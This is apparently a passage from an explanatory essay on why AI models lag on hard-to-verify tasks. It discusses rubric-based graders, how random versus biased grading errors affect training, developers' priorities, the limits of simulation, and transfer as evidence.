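Uncheckable work can also become checkable. Wei points out that preparation can make checking easy, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest and a good set of test cases does for a program. Kim notes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that a task may contain smaller problems that can be checked even if the whole cannot. Fable's fact-checking agents worked this way.

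Developers can use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Another model scores each point, and the weighted total becomes the reward. For a business plan, the points might include a named group of customers, realistic costs and evidence of demand, but a plan can satisfy every point and still fail.

The effect of a flawed grader depends on the kind of flaw. In the example of the model that learns to check its own work, suppose the grader marks a random 40% of answers incorrectly. The difference in reward between checking and not checking falls from 0.6 to 0.12. Training then takes 50 rounds instead of 10, but produces the same final behavior.

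Now suppose the grader favors confident writing and passes 60% of the hasty answers but 50% of the checked ones. After ten rounds, the model checks its work 4% of the time instead of 10%, and further training lowers the rate more. Random grading errors increase the amount of training a skill needs, but a consistent bias like this one trains the model in the wrong skill.

A model that grades philosophical arguments worse than people do, as in METR's result, is a doubtful source of rewards for training another model to argue, at least until someone knows whether its errors are random. The consulting experiment gives some reason to expect bias in human graders too, since GPT-4 improved the consultants' notes but made their recommendations worse.

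Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is 90% confident that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* reports that his main remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

### Does the gap only reflect what companies choose to train?

Developers work hardest on what they expect to sell or use themselves, which at present means programming above all. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, raises this as a reason METR's trend might be misleading. According to jc-aiwiki's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, notes on a 2026 talk, Karpathy named company focus and economic value as additional causes of jaggedness. GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, reportedly because OpenAI had added chess games to the training data.

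Chess had always been fully checkable, so an easy check does not give models a skill until somebody decides to train them with it. Clock reading may be another example, since programs could generate clock faces and mark the answers years before models improved at reading them. For checkable tasks, a forecaster therefore needs to know which skills developers want models to have, as well as which ones they can check.

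Developers' priorities explain less about where AI is weak. Companies have spent heavily for years on self-driving cars and robots, yet progress has been slower than in mathematics, which earns far less money, as one would expect if the lack of an accurate simulation that takes little compute were a real obstacle. Whether priorities explain weakness in creative and strategic work is an open question, because outsiders do not know how much developers have tried to train AI for it.

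### Structural, or expensive to remove?

If the rule is right, AI models are weak at uncheckable work mostly because training lacks good rewards for it, and supplying those rewards would remove the weakness without a new architecture. Some rewards are much harder to obtain than others, however. A company can pay for more graders and more computation, but it has to wait ten years to see the result of a ten-year strategy.

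According to Lee, when simulation fails, robotics companies pay people to demonstrate a task, or release a robot that doesn't yet work well and let it improve through trial and error. Both are much slower and more expensive than simulation. Narayanan expects something similar for AI agents in general, because much of their learning has to happen during real work in real organisations, which limits how fast they can learn.

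Part of the weakness could still be structural. Jobs that people can learn only by working in one office require long-term memory, which saved notes may not fully replace. Adversaries are a separate problem because they look for new weaknesses after each repair.

Transfer, where practice on checkable tasks also improves performance on uncheckable ones, would weaken the rule most quickly. In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan agreed that this is what to watch for. Narayanan said that substantial generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against a speed limit. Fable's business plan may be a small sign of transfer, but outsiders cannot tell because they do not know whether Anthropic trained the model on business plans.

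Many people expect AI to begin disrupting professions other than programming and mathematics on a massive scale in 2027 or 2028. Lee does not think it will. Such disruption would be evidence against the rule, but its absence would be weaker evidence for the rule, because slow adoption could also explain it.
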